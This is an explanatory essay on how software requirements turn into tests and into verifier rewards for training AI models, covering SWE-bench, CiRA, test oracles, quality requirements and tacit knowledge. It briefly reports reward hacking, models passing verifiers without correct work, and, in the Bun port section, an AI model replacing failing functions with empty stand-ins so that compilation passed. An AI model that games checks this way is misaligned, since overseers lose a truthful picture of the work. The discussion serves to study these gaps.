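# Requirements engineering and the limits of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

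## Requirements, tests and rewards: the background

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that studies how people find out, write down and agree on what a system should do. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The two fields developed separately, but they share a problem, because in both of them another person or a program has to decide whether somebody has got what they wanted.

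Suppose a doctor on a hospital ward asks for software that will "let clinicians open a patient's record quickly". A programmer could not build from this yet, because "quickly" has no number attached and "record" could mean a one-page summary or twenty years of scans. An analyst spends a morning on the ward and finds that delay matters most at the bedside, just before somebody gives a drug. She writes a requirement, which is a condition that people want the system to bring about in the world where they use it. Hers is that a clinician at the bedside can read the patient's allergies and current medication within three seconds of asking. A developer turns this into a specification, the written description of what the software itself must do. Here, the server must return a summary of the record within half a second of receiving a valid patient number. A tester then writes a script that fills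 a test server with 1,000 invented patients, sends 100 requests, and fails the program if any reply takes longer than half a second. If a company uses that script to train a model to write such software, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Each step made the doctor's request easier to check, and each left something out. There is no bedside anywhere in the script.

### From wants to specifications

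Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes requirements engineering as eliciting, evaluating, specifying, consolidating and changing what a software-intensive system has to achieve, including its qualities and constraints. The work usually starts with elicitation, in which analysts find out requirements from stakeholders (anyone with an interest in what the system does, from users and buyers to regulators) by interviewing them, watching them work or showing them a prototype. During analysis, they look for gaps, vague wording and conflicts, and the stakeholders settle the conflicts through negotiation. After the specification is written, the analysts validate it by checking with the stakeholders that it describes what they want. Real projects do not go through these activities in a strict order, and a prototype shown late in a project often leads to another round of elicitation.

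Pohl, in *Requirements Engineering*, adds that the document should also contain criteria for measuring how far the system satisfies each requirement. Practitioners call these fit criteria, and the three-second limit is one. Validation is harder to quantify because it depends on knowing the field. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, reports that analysts need a thorough understanding of constraints and risks before they can tell whether requirements are consistent, complete and feasible. On the ward, one such constraint might be that six nurses share two tablets.

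In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summed up a related distinction between verification, which is checking whether we are building the product right, and validation, which is checking whether we are building the right product. The "verifiable" in RLVR refers to verification in Boehm's sense. The tester's script performs verification, since it compares the program with the half-second rule. Checking whether the half-second rule was the right rule is validation, which people can only do by going back to the ward.

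### How a correct program can fail its users

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the problem a logical form in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They distinguished the machine (the computer and software that a project will build) from the environment (the part of the real world that matters to the project). Requirements concern the environment. Zave later wrote in a summary of the paper that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

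Their scheme has three parts. R is the set of requirements. K is domain knowledge, the statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. S is the specification, which describes how the machine behaves at the point where it meets the environment. The aim is to find an S for which

K, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows by proof from K and S together. In the hospital, R is the three-second limit at the bedside and S is the half-second limit at the server. K has to supply the rest: the clinician is already logged in, and the network and the tablet add no more than two and a half seconds.

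R can't always be programmed directly, because it may concern events that the computer can't detect. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, but the turnstile's computer has no sensor for entries. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. A visitor has to push the barrier before each entry, and nobody can push a locked barrier. With these two facts in K, a rule about coins, pushes and locks can guarantee that nobody enters without paying.

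*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes Zave and Jackson's conditions for completing requirements engineering. There must be a proof that K and S entail R, and another that K and S do not contradict each other. The customer must also accept each requirement and agree that R as a whole expresses everything they want from the project, and somebody must confirm that every statement in K is true of the environment. Zave and Jackson describe the customer's acceptance and the confirmation of K as informal. Even in this very formal account, then, the proofs rest on human judgements about what people want and how the world works. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), once a suitable K and S are in hand, the remaining work is largely the technical matter of implementing S. A program can score this implementation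 work more readily than the rest.

A program can meet S while R fails, and one reason is that K is false. Suppose the hospital's tablets log clinicians out after five idle minutes, and logging in again takes twenty seconds. The server still replies in half a second and every test passes, but a nurse who has been logged out waits more than twenty seconds to see the allergies. Van Lamsweerde describes a similar case in which software releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to leave. Air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day the software could release the brake when the driver wants to stay put. He also mentions a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw airport in the rain. A possible cause is that the braking logic relied on the wheels turning if and only if the plane is moving along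 the runway, which is false when a plane slides on a film of water. Checking the software against its specification would not have exposed either assumption.

The other reason is that S is incomplete. The half-second rule doesn't cover how fresh the summary must be. A program that copies every record at midnight and answers from the copy will meet the rule, but a clinician using it at four in the afternoon will see the medication as recorded at midnight. The requirement included the word "current", but the developer left it out of the specification.

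Tests add another gap because they check S only on the cases that somebody thought to write. The tester's script used 1,000 patients, so it would pass a program that becomes very slow with two million. A formal proof that the program meets S would close this gap but leave the one between S and R unchanged.

### How a verifier trains a model

Unlike a score in ordinary testing, the score in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) determines which of a model's outputs the training will make more likely. The program that gives the score is called the verifier. Nathan Lambert and colleagues coined the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that second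 model with a function that checks the answer.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two small examples of verifiable rewards. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and a final answer, and the verifier compares that answer with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier runs the code to check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

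In symbols, x is a task, y is the model's output and r(x, y) is the reward. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to choose the model's parameters θ so as to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

E is the average over the training tasks and over the outputs the model samples for each. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the model's pass rate. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started.

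To raise the pass rate, developers have the model attempt the same task several times and score the attempts against each other. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the mean and the spread of the group's rewards set the value of each attempt. For attempt i in a group of G attempts, the value, or "advantage", is

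Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

Suppose the model tries a task eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. The update makes the passing outputs more probable and the failing ones less so. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. Lambert notes that training may go over the same few tasks hundreds or thousands of times.

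Neither K nor R appears in this arithmetic, so what people wanted affects this part of the training only if it is reflected in r. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR with eliminating the subjectivity of training on human preferences. This is a fair description of the scoring, because a deterministic verifier always gives the same output the same score, but somebody still chose what to check. That choice hardly matters for the sum of the primes, because the person asking wants the right number and the verifier checks for it. Software is harder, because much of what people want from it happens outside the computer.

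### How a repository becomes a coding task

Writing verifiers for software by hand would be slow, so researchers collect tests that programmers have already written. The best-known format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which was designed as a benchmark for comparing models. It draws on GitHub, a site where developers keep a project's code in a repository. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a text called an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which often includes new tests.

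Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after each developer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not receive the tests that will decide its score, so people call them hidden tests. It returns a patch, a list of lines to change. The verifier applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the patch has dealt with the issue, and regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass. The median task has 51 regression tests. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved.

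Fail-to-pass tests are the smaller group. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more, so in the other 60% a single test is the only check on everything new that the issue's author wanted. The developer who made the fix also supplied that test, and it reflects the developer's reading of the issue. The test may call a new function by a name that the developer chose and nobody could guess from the issue. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose logs contained errors of this sort.

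Others have since automated the process and applied it to training data. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a pipeline that used a small language model to turn 269 of 671 issues into working tasks, at an average cost of $0.045 each. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors to SWE-bench that cover other programming languages, issues with images, and building new features. Professional developers also vetted a 500-task version for OpenAI because some of the original issues were underspecified and some of the tests were misleading, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025).

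### What the verifier leaves out

The verifier checks part of S, but people want R. When that part differs from R, the score can be too high or too low.

A false accept occurs when the verifier passes work that the stakeholders would reject, such as the server that answers from last night's copy. Lambert's three Fibonacci checks would also pass a function that returns 55 for every number above 1. A false reject occurs when the verifier fails work that the stakeholders would accept. In Jackson and Zave's zoo example, a teacher may pay for a whole class and then send the children through, so the zoo does not want coins and entries to alternate strictly. A test that required alternation would fail a good turnstile.

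*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one way RLVR can fail, in which the model finds solutions that pass verification without being correct. It omits false rejects, which train a model away from good work, and it doesn't define "correct". The midnight copy is correct by the specification, so no amount of extra testing against that specification would catch it.

The idea that a goal for an AI system is a kind of requirement is older than RLVR. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) discussed the worry that a very capable AI could do great harm by pursuing a badly stated goal, much as King Midas got exactly what he had wished for. They thought this sounded like a requirements problem and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had pointed this out before. They expected goals to be ambiguous and incomplete. Formal logic would help with ambiguity,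 though somebody would still have to link the word "paperclip" in a formula to paperclips in the world. They saw no general solution for incompleteness. They also argued that existing versions of the Zave and Jackson relation cover only the stakeholders' goals, and that a theory for such an AI would also need to include the system's own goals, which it might change while running. The paper is short and conceptual, and it deals with a hypothetical superintelligence, without experiments or any discussion of test suites. But a reward function is also a written goal, so the problems of ambiguity and incompleteness apply to it too.

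A want can fail to reach the verifier in four ways, and the hospital could easily run into all of them. First, the want may have no measurable criterion. The doctor would like the summary to be clear at a glance, but nobody has agreed on a number for that. Second, it may go unstated because it seems too obvious to mention, such as the need for one patient's record to leave the screen before the next one opens. Third, it may not exist yet. After a month with the new system, the nurses may start to want a warning whenever a dose has changed since their last shift. Fourth, people may disagree about it. The privacy officer wants clinicians to type a reason before they open a record, but that takes longer than three seconds.

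## Which stated requirements can become automatic checks

Suppose the ward's pharmacist writes that the system should "promptly warn the nurse if a drug conflicts with a patient's allergy". Everybody at the hospital agrees with this requirement, but a program can't score anything with it until somebody adds a fit criterion, a set of test inputs, an oracle (whatever supplies the right result for each input) and a rule for turning the results into a score.

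### From a sentence to a score

| Step | Information added | Who can supply it | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit criterion | What counts as a conflict, and a number for "promptly" | Pharmacist, nurses, analyst | A warning within one second of the scan, for any drug in the same family as the allergen |
| Test inputs | The situations to try | Tester, or a program that generates them | A patient with a penicillin allergy and a scan of amoxicillin |
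| Oracle | The right result in each situation | Pharmacist, or a drug database | Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a warning must appear |
| Score | How to combine the results | Whoever builds the training task | 1 if every case passes, otherwise 0 |

A fit criterion needs a unit and a method of measurement as well as a number. The consultant Tom Gilb devised a notation called Planguage with separate entries for the scale (what to measure, and in which unit), the meter (how to measure it) and the goal (the level to reach). For the allergy warning, the scale might be seconds from scan to warning, and the meter could be an observer with a stopwatch or a timestamp on the server. The timestamp is much easier to automate, but it leaves out delays added by the network and the tablet.

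Different people supply the criterion in different companies, and sometimes nobody writes it down. For *Documentation of Quality Requirements in Agile Software Development*, Behutiye, Seppänen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 15 practitioners at four companies that work in short cycles with light documentation. Product owners, project managers and usability designers all recorded quality requirements. Some teams wrote them as acceptance criteria, which are conditions a feature must meet, or put them in a "definition of done", a team's checklist for finished work. Others agreed on them in person without documenting them. A pipeline that builds training tasks from repositories can't recover these undocumented criteria.

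Even a written number may be a guess, and a verifier applies a guess as strictly as a well-founded limit. Larsson, Borg and Olsson (2016), in *Testing Quality Requirements of a System-of-Systems in the Public Sector*, report on a Swedish government agency that was joining 12 systems to manage EU subsidies. Some of the agency's target levels were early guesses, and the testers had to plan again after these were corrected. *Towards an Approach for Analysing the Strategic Alignment of Software Requirements* (2013) cites a survey in which unrealistic numbers led to long delays and higher costs.

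The score can cover only the situations that the test inputs recreate, and some are hard to recreate. The Swedish agency expected about 500 simultaneous users at peak times, and its testers would have had to imitate their activity while other systems exchanged data and read from the same databases. The requirements did not state which activities could run in parallel, or how fast the system should be when they did.

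The scoring rule reflects a value judgment about how much each kind of error matters. A missed allergy warning could kill a patient, while a false alarm wastes a few seconds, although nurses who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss them. A score with one point per correct case treats the two errors alike. A pharmacist would probably weight them differently, but the person who builds the training task may never have talked to one.

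### Working through "if A or B, then C"

Requirements that state a condition and a result are the easiest to convert into automatic checks, because they contain both the input and the correct output. *CiRA* (Frattini, Fischbach and Bauer, 2023) describes an open-source tool of the same name that turns such sentences into test descriptions. In the paper's example, the system must shut down when somebody pushes a red button or the power fails.

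The tool first checks whether the sentence is conditional. It then labels the causes, "somebody pushes the button" (A) and "the power fails" (B), and the effect, "the system shuts down" (C), and draws a graph in which A and B lead to C through an "or". A and B have four true-or-false combinations, but the tool keeps only three. It makes each cause true on its own to show that either is enough for C, and makes both false to show that C can be false.

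| Test | Button pushed (A) | Power fails (B) | System shuts down (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No |

Frattini and colleagues see no need for a fourth test with both causes true, because tests 1 and 2 already show that either cause can produce the effect. For n causes joined by "or", the same method gives n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, so ten causes need 11 tests rather than 1,024.

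The saving depends on an assumption about how programs go wrong. Suppose a programmer writes "exactly one of A and B" by mistake. The program passes all three tests but keeps running if somebody pushes the button during a power failure. The tests can therefore cover the logic of the sentence and still miss a program that breaks it.

Test 3 also depends on how people read the word "if". *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements* (Fischbach, Frattini et al., 2022) distinguishes two readings. Read as an implication, (A or B) ⇒ C, the requirement doesn't specify what happens when neither cause is present. Only tests 1 and 2 follow from it, and a system that never switches on would pass both. Read as an equivalence, (A or B) ⇔ C, the requirement means the system must shut down if and only if one of the causes occurs, so test 3 follows too. The same research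 group had earlier found that practitioners disagree about which reading is right, so CiRA lets the user choose.

### What CiRA could and could not generate

Fischbach and colleagues compared an earlier version of CiRA with tests written by hand at Allianz (insurance), Ericsson (telecommunications) and Kostal (car components).

| Company | Requirements | Conditional | Tests written by hand | Of these, CiRA generated |
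|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | 219 | 127 | 309 | 235 (76.1%) |
| Ericsson | 109 | 49 | 65 | 41 (63.1%) |
| Kostal | 135 | 79 | 204 | 139 (68.1%) |
| Total | 463 | 255 | 578 | 415 (71.8%) |

The 71.8% is a share of the hand-written tests for the conditional requirements. The study did not count tests for the other 208 requirements, which describe process flows or static facts, so 71.8% is not the share of requirements that a program can check. The excluded requirements are not always harder to check. For example, one form at Kostal requires a named signal to have its initial value, which a program can check with a single comparison.

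Conditional requirements made up 55% of the total, ranging from 45% at Ericsson to 59% at Kostal. In the acceptance criteria for Germany's Covid contact-tracing app, the Corona-Warn-App, Frattini and colleagues counted 26 conditional sentences out of 72, or 36%. Conditional requirements are common, but much of a typical specification takes some other form.

CiRA failed to generate 163 of the hand-written tests. Adding up the three companies' results gives the reasons:

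- For 85 tests, the requirement lacked the necessary information, and the human testers had supplied it from their knowledge of the field.
- Another 50 belonged to conditional requirements that CiRA had classified as not conditional.
- CiRA missed 14 because it misread how the causes and effects were connected.
- The last 14 were superfluous, according to test designers at the companies.

The reading errors, which affect 64 tests, are probably the easiest of these failures to fix with a newer model. CiRA relies on BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, and a current model should read such sentences better. For another 85 tests, about 15% of the total, the requirement lacks necessary information, which a newer model could only find in another document or guess from general knowledge.

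CiRA also produced 136 tests that the companies did not have. The test designers judged 80 of these relevant, and 67 of the 80 were negative cases, which check that an effect does not occur when its conditions aren't met. People had mostly tested that the right conditions produce the effect and forgotten the negative cases. If the tests in public repositories have the same gap, which seems likely, verifiers built from them will accept programs that produce the effect when they shouldn't.

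The remaining 56 tests were irrelevant, and 36 of them described situations that can't occur in practice. Ericsson accounted for 28 of those. People still have to sort through the output and then turn each description into code that sets up the situation and detects the result.

### Where the right answer comes from

The red-button sentence specifies the correct behaviour, but many requirements do not. In a 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Earl Barr and colleagues described the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A program can generate a million inputs in seconds, but finding the right output for each is often much harder. Without an automatic oracle to check the outputs, a person has to judge them.

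A small example shows how much the various kinds of oracle differ. Let f(w) be the dose in milligrams that a program recommends for a child weighing w kilograms, for a drug given at 15 mg per kilogram up to a maximum of 500 mg.

A test can compare a program's output with an expected value. For example, a pharmacist works out that a 20 kg child needs 300 mg, and the test checks that f(20) = 300. This is precise, but it covers only the weights for which somebody has already worked out the dose.

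A property test checks a rule that should hold for every input, such as that the dose f(w) is at most 500 for any weight w. Nobody has to know the right dose for each weight, so a program can try a million random weights. The weakest properties, such as "the program does not crash", apply to nearly all software.

**Relations between outputs.** A child who weighs twice as much needs twice the dose, up to the maximum, so f(2w) = 2f(w) as long as 2w is no more than 33 kg. Metamorphic testing checks relations like this one. It is useful for programs such as weather models, where nobody knows the right output for a given input but people know how the output should change when the input changes.

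If the hospital already has a dose calculator g, the test can use it as a reference program and check that f(w) = g(w) for any number of weights w. Any mistake in g then becomes part of the standard.

A formal proof can show that f(w) ≤ 500 for every possible weight w, and a proof checker can confirm each step. The proof establishes only the statement someone chose to prove.

A test for a measured threshold times the program and compares the result with a limit. Timings vary from run to run, so a program close to the limit can pass one run and fail the next.

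A program that recommends 0 mg for every child never exceeds the maximum, and it passes a doubling check because twice zero is zero. It is also very fast, and proving that its doses stay below 500 mg is trivial. Only the expected values and the reference program would expose it. A verifier with thousands of checks can therefore still accept a useless program if every check is of a kind that such a program can pass.

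### When an existing program supplies the specification

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, with the old version and its tests as the main standard. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he supervised Claude as it ported 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

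The port needed very little new specification, because Sumner wanted the new program to behave like the old one. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

The port went through other checks besides the tests. For each piece of work, one instance of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for bugs in it. Sumner read much of the code side by side with the original and tried commands by hand. After merging the port, his team added continuous testing with generated inputs and 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic began using the port in its coding product, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the version number of the unreleased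 Rust edition in his own copy of Claude Code.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In one of them, Claude had left a placeholder of 64 where the original had a block size of 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The test suite had still passed, so this was a false accept.

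Sumner also describes what amounts to a false reject. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error, because the old version would run out of stack memory. The Rust version used less stack memory and read the file without an error, so it failed the test.

The reference program had its own faults. The new version fixes 128 reproducible bugs in the last Zig release, which had the same test suite. Building one project 2,000 times in a row raised memory use to 6,745 MB in the old version and 609 MB in the new one. Claude also copied at least one error from the Zig code. A verifier that required identical behaviour would have penalised some of the fixes, including a minor one that corrected the colours of the help text.

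Early in the port, when the goal was to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. Sumner could see that this was wrong because the original functions were there to compare and later steps would run the tests. A new product has no earlier version that settles every question about what it should do, so the port's success is evidence about rewriting more than about software development in general.

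### When a requirement is about how well

Quality requirements concern how well a system works, including its speed, security, usability and ease of maintenance. Practitioners often call them non-functional requirements, to distinguish them from requirements about what the system does.

The software engineering researcher Martin Glinz argued in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) that this separation depends partly on how the requirement is written. The ward could express the same security concern in three ways. If it asks that "patient records must be secure", people have to judge whether the system complies. If it asks that the system log clinicians out after five idle minutes, a short test can check that. If it asks that a hired team of attackers fail to break in within ten working days, checking requires a trial with skilled people. The log-out rule is the easiest to check, but it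 covers only a small part of what people mean by "secure".

A softgoal is a goal with no clear line between met and unmet. Ease of use is an example, since a system can be easy enough for an experienced nurse but too hard for a new one. Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s and described softgoals that are met well enough as "satisficed", a term they borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon.

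Some softgoals have a usable scale behind them. Larsson and colleagues illustrate this with QUPER, a model in which quality runs along a continuum with breakpoints. In their example, a response time above five seconds makes the product useless, users notice no improvement below half a second, and one second is the target. A pass-or-fail reward at one second gives 0 to a reply in 1.1 seconds and also to one in 20. A graded reward could follow the breakpoints instead. The simplest version, for a response time of t seconds, is

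r(t) = 1 if t ≤ 0.5; (5 − t) / 4.5 if 0.5 < t < 5; 0 if t ≥ 5

This gives 0.89 at one second, 0.87 at 1.1 seconds and 0 at 20 seconds. The straight line between the breakpoints is a simplification. QUPER assumes a curve, and finding its shape would require asking users.

Other softgoals have no scale. *Managing Quality Requirements Using Activity-Based Quality Models* (2016) gives two requirements for a car's dashboard instruments. One sets a tolerance of ±1.5 degrees for the position of a pointer. The other, that the display be unambiguous, has no number. The car's specification instead contains a design rule that the engine warning light must have its own place outside the crowded digital display. Anybody can check whether the light is there, but that doesn't show whether drivers understand it. For qualities like this, developers can also have a person or a model grade the result against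 written criteria.

### How often quality requirements carry numbers

*An investigation of how quality requirements are specified in industrial practice* (Berntsson Svensson, Olsson and Regnell, 2013) examined a subcontractor's specification for mobile phones. Of its 2,178 requirements, 827 (38%) were quality requirements, and 56% of those had numbers. Larsson and colleagues cite another study, of three specifications at a company that made safety-critical software, where the share ranged from 5% to 45%. At the Swedish agency, requirements on performance and reliability often had numbers, while those in other categories used less precise terms.

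With so few specifications, the range of 5% to 56% matters more than any average. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues concluded that numbers were inappropriate for many of the requirements they read, so a low share doesn't always mean careless work. A requirement can also contain a number that nobody has agreed how to measure.

When a requirement lacks a criterion, its wording often shows it. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) calls such signs requirement smells, after the "code smells" that programmers use as hints of bad code. Its list, taken from the international requirements engineering standard ISO 29148, includes subjective words ("user friendly"), loopholes ("as far as possible"), and unverifiable terms (sensors with "sufficient" accuracy).

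Femmer and colleagues built a tool that detects these signs with word lists and grammatical analysis, and tried it on documents from three companies and a university. On average, 59% of its warnings were right (its precision) and it found 82% of the smells present (its recall), though both figures varied a lot. A smell is only a hint, and a reviewer may decide that the wording is fine in context. When the hint is right, the tool has found a gap in the requirement but can't fill it, so somebody who knows the sensors still has to decide what accuracy is sufficient.

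### Behaviour and testability

A widely quoted result suggests that many quality requirements are more testable than their name implies. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, collected 346 requirements labelled as non-functional or as some kind of quality in 11 industrial specifications. They excluded 56, split others that contained several demands, and ended with 530.

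They classified 74.7% of the 530 requirements as describing behaviour, either visible from outside the system, such as a maximum delay (51.5%), or inside it, such as communication between components (23.2%). The other 25.3% concerned how people build, describe or present the system, such as which operating system it must run on.

The 51.5% is more relevant here than the 74.7%, because Eckhardt and colleagues say that system tests could have been specified for about that share, though they did not write the tests. One of their examples requires a mean time between failures above a certain number of hours. If that number were 10,000, a test on one machine would take more than a year.

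A requirement can describe behaviour without having a fit criterion. The behavioural group includes a requirement that critical components restart after a failure "when feasible", which is a loophole in Femmer's sense. The non-behavioural group includes some easy checks, such as whether software runs on a given operating system, which a program can find out in seconds. Eckhardt and colleagues excluded 56 requirements, some of them because they were too vague or incomplete to understand, so the sample leaves out some of the least testable requirements.

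The classification was difficult. In a pre-study reported in *How to specify Non-functional Requirements to support seamless modeling?* (2015), Eckhardt, Méndez Fernández and Vogelsang had two researchers classify small samples independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. One decision was whether a requirement described external behaviour, internal behaviour or neither. Kappa for this decision was −0.03 in the first round and 0.34 in the second, after the team had written a decision tree. For the main study, two of the team worked through the requirements together.

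They also ran into the problem Glinz had described. They classified "The system shall authenticate the user" as external behaviour but a demand for an "authentication component" as internal, even though the user's need could be the same in both cases. The percentages therefore depend on how engineers at five companies worded their requirements.

Most practitioners think they can test quality requirements, with effort. *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 103 practitioners on 21 statements from research papers. Most respondents (86%) disagreed that testing quality requirements is impossible, but 55% agreed that most types are difficult to test properly. The 86% is less striking than it looks, because the paper that the statement came from made a narrower claim, about requirements expressed in terms that nobody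 can measure. Respondents who considered security important were more likely than others to think testing impossible.

### Test, analysis, inspection and demonstration

Engineers who build aircraft, satellites and other large systems have never expected to test every requirement. Systems engineering standards list four verification methods, and engineers commonly choose one or more for each requirement when they write it.

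In a **test**, engineers run the product under controlled conditions and compare measurements with a limit. In a **demonstration**, they run it only to show that it can do something, usually without detailed measurements. In an **inspection**, someone examines the product or its documents, for instance to confirm that a label is in place. In an **analysis**, engineers use calculation, modelling or simulation where a test would be too slow, expensive or dangerous, for instance to check that a satellite will last 15 years.

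Eckhardt's figures give a rough idea of how software quality requirements might divide among the four verification methods. The half that describe external behaviour are candidates for test or demonstration, while the rest would more often need inspection or analysis. At least 68 of the 530 requirements refer to a standard, such as a company style guide or a safety rule, and checking those can mean hiring an auditor.

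None of the four methods is automatic in itself. A program can do some inspections well, such as confirming that all the code is in Java, and a script can run a server timing test thousands of times. But demonstrating that a new nurse can find the allergy list without help requires a different nurse each time. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of scores for attempts at the same task, so a check has to be repeatable with little time and labor, as well as valid. Ease of maintenance is especially hard to check this way, because the evidence comes from programmers who have to change the code months later.

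## Tacit requirements: what people want but do not say

A tacit requirement is one that people hold and apply but have not stated, so nobody can write a fit criterion or a test for it. Even a vague requirement such as "patient records must be secure" shows an analyst that somebody cares about security, and the analyst can ask for details, but a tacit requirement provides no such hint.

In *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out that leaving things unsaid spares everyone tedious detail, provided they share an understanding of what is left out. People who do this are usually not being careless. A nurse who asks another nurse to "check the allergies" doesn't explain which screen to open or what to do about a match, but a programmer who has never worked on a ward lacks the understanding the nurses share.

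### Knowns and unknowns

In 2002 the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld told reporters that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. According to *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023), Gervasi and colleagues added the missing combination, the unknown known, and applied all four to conversations between customers and analysts.

| Class | Who knows what | On the ward |
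|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer has told the analyst | The three-second limit at the bedside |
| Known unknown | The customer hasn't said it, but the analyst knows to ask | How nurses record a dose they gave late |
| Unknown known | The customer knows it, and the analyst doesn't suspect that it exists | Nurses read the screen from the far side of the bed |
| Unknown unknown | Neither of them knows it | A rule on alarm sounds that neither has heard of |

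Tacit requirements are unknown knowns. *Unknown knowns* (2011), the summary of a conference panel, gives four reasons why a customer's knowledge may never reach the analyst. The customer may withhold it for personal advantage, not realise that it is valuable, try and fail to explain it, or not know that they have it.

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, turn the idea into a formula. Let k\* be a piece of information, c the customer and a the analyst. The customer says something that conveys a different but related piece of information, k. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

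tacit(k\*) = relevant(k\*) ∧ accessible(c, k\*) ∧ ¬expressible(c, k\*) ∧ articulated(c, k) ∧ ¬accessible(a, k\*)

In words, k\* matters to the project and the customer can draw on it, but the customer's words don't fully express it and the analyst can't get it from those words. But the customer has said k, which gives the analyst something to ask about.

The class of unknown unknowns is too broad to help decide which requirements could be included in a test suite. Something that neither person in a conversation about requirements knows may be common knowledge in another office, or nobody may have thought of it yet.

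### Four ways a requirement goes unstated

Ferrari and colleagues held 34 practice interviews with 18 people who had ideas for new software. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. The interviews include an example of each way a requirement can go unstated.

Some requirements are easy to state, but people leave them out because they seem obvious or unimportant. An art historian wanted software to help him attribute paintings to artists by comparing pictures. He knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in specialised photo archives, but he didn't think this mattered. The analyst learned of it by asking whether the files were JPEGs or TIFFs. After that, a tester could easily check that the program accepts a scan of an old photograph. Testers sometimes add such checks without being told, as some did at the three companies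 in the CiRA comparison.

Some tacit requirements are hard to put into words. One customer wanted an app that shows a room with its walls in a new colour, and said that it should change the colour "taking light into account". The analyst did not understand this until he had asked some questions and learned that the app should keep the shades that different lighting gives to a wall. This is specific enough to test in part, by comparing the pattern of light and dark before and after the change, but a person would still have to judge whether the wall looks real.

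Sometimes a requirement goes unstated because the person who knows it wasn't interviewed. A mechanical engineer at a public research institution wanted software to help him buy components, and said that a recent rule obliged him to search all the sellers of each one. The analyst thought this was impossible, and when he was asked about it, the engineer said that the rule was changing. It became clear that he didn't know what it required. Somebody else did, or at least the text of the rule existed. Purchasing rules often state conditions and results, so many of them could become tests as easily as the red-button sentence did, once somebody finds the right person or document.

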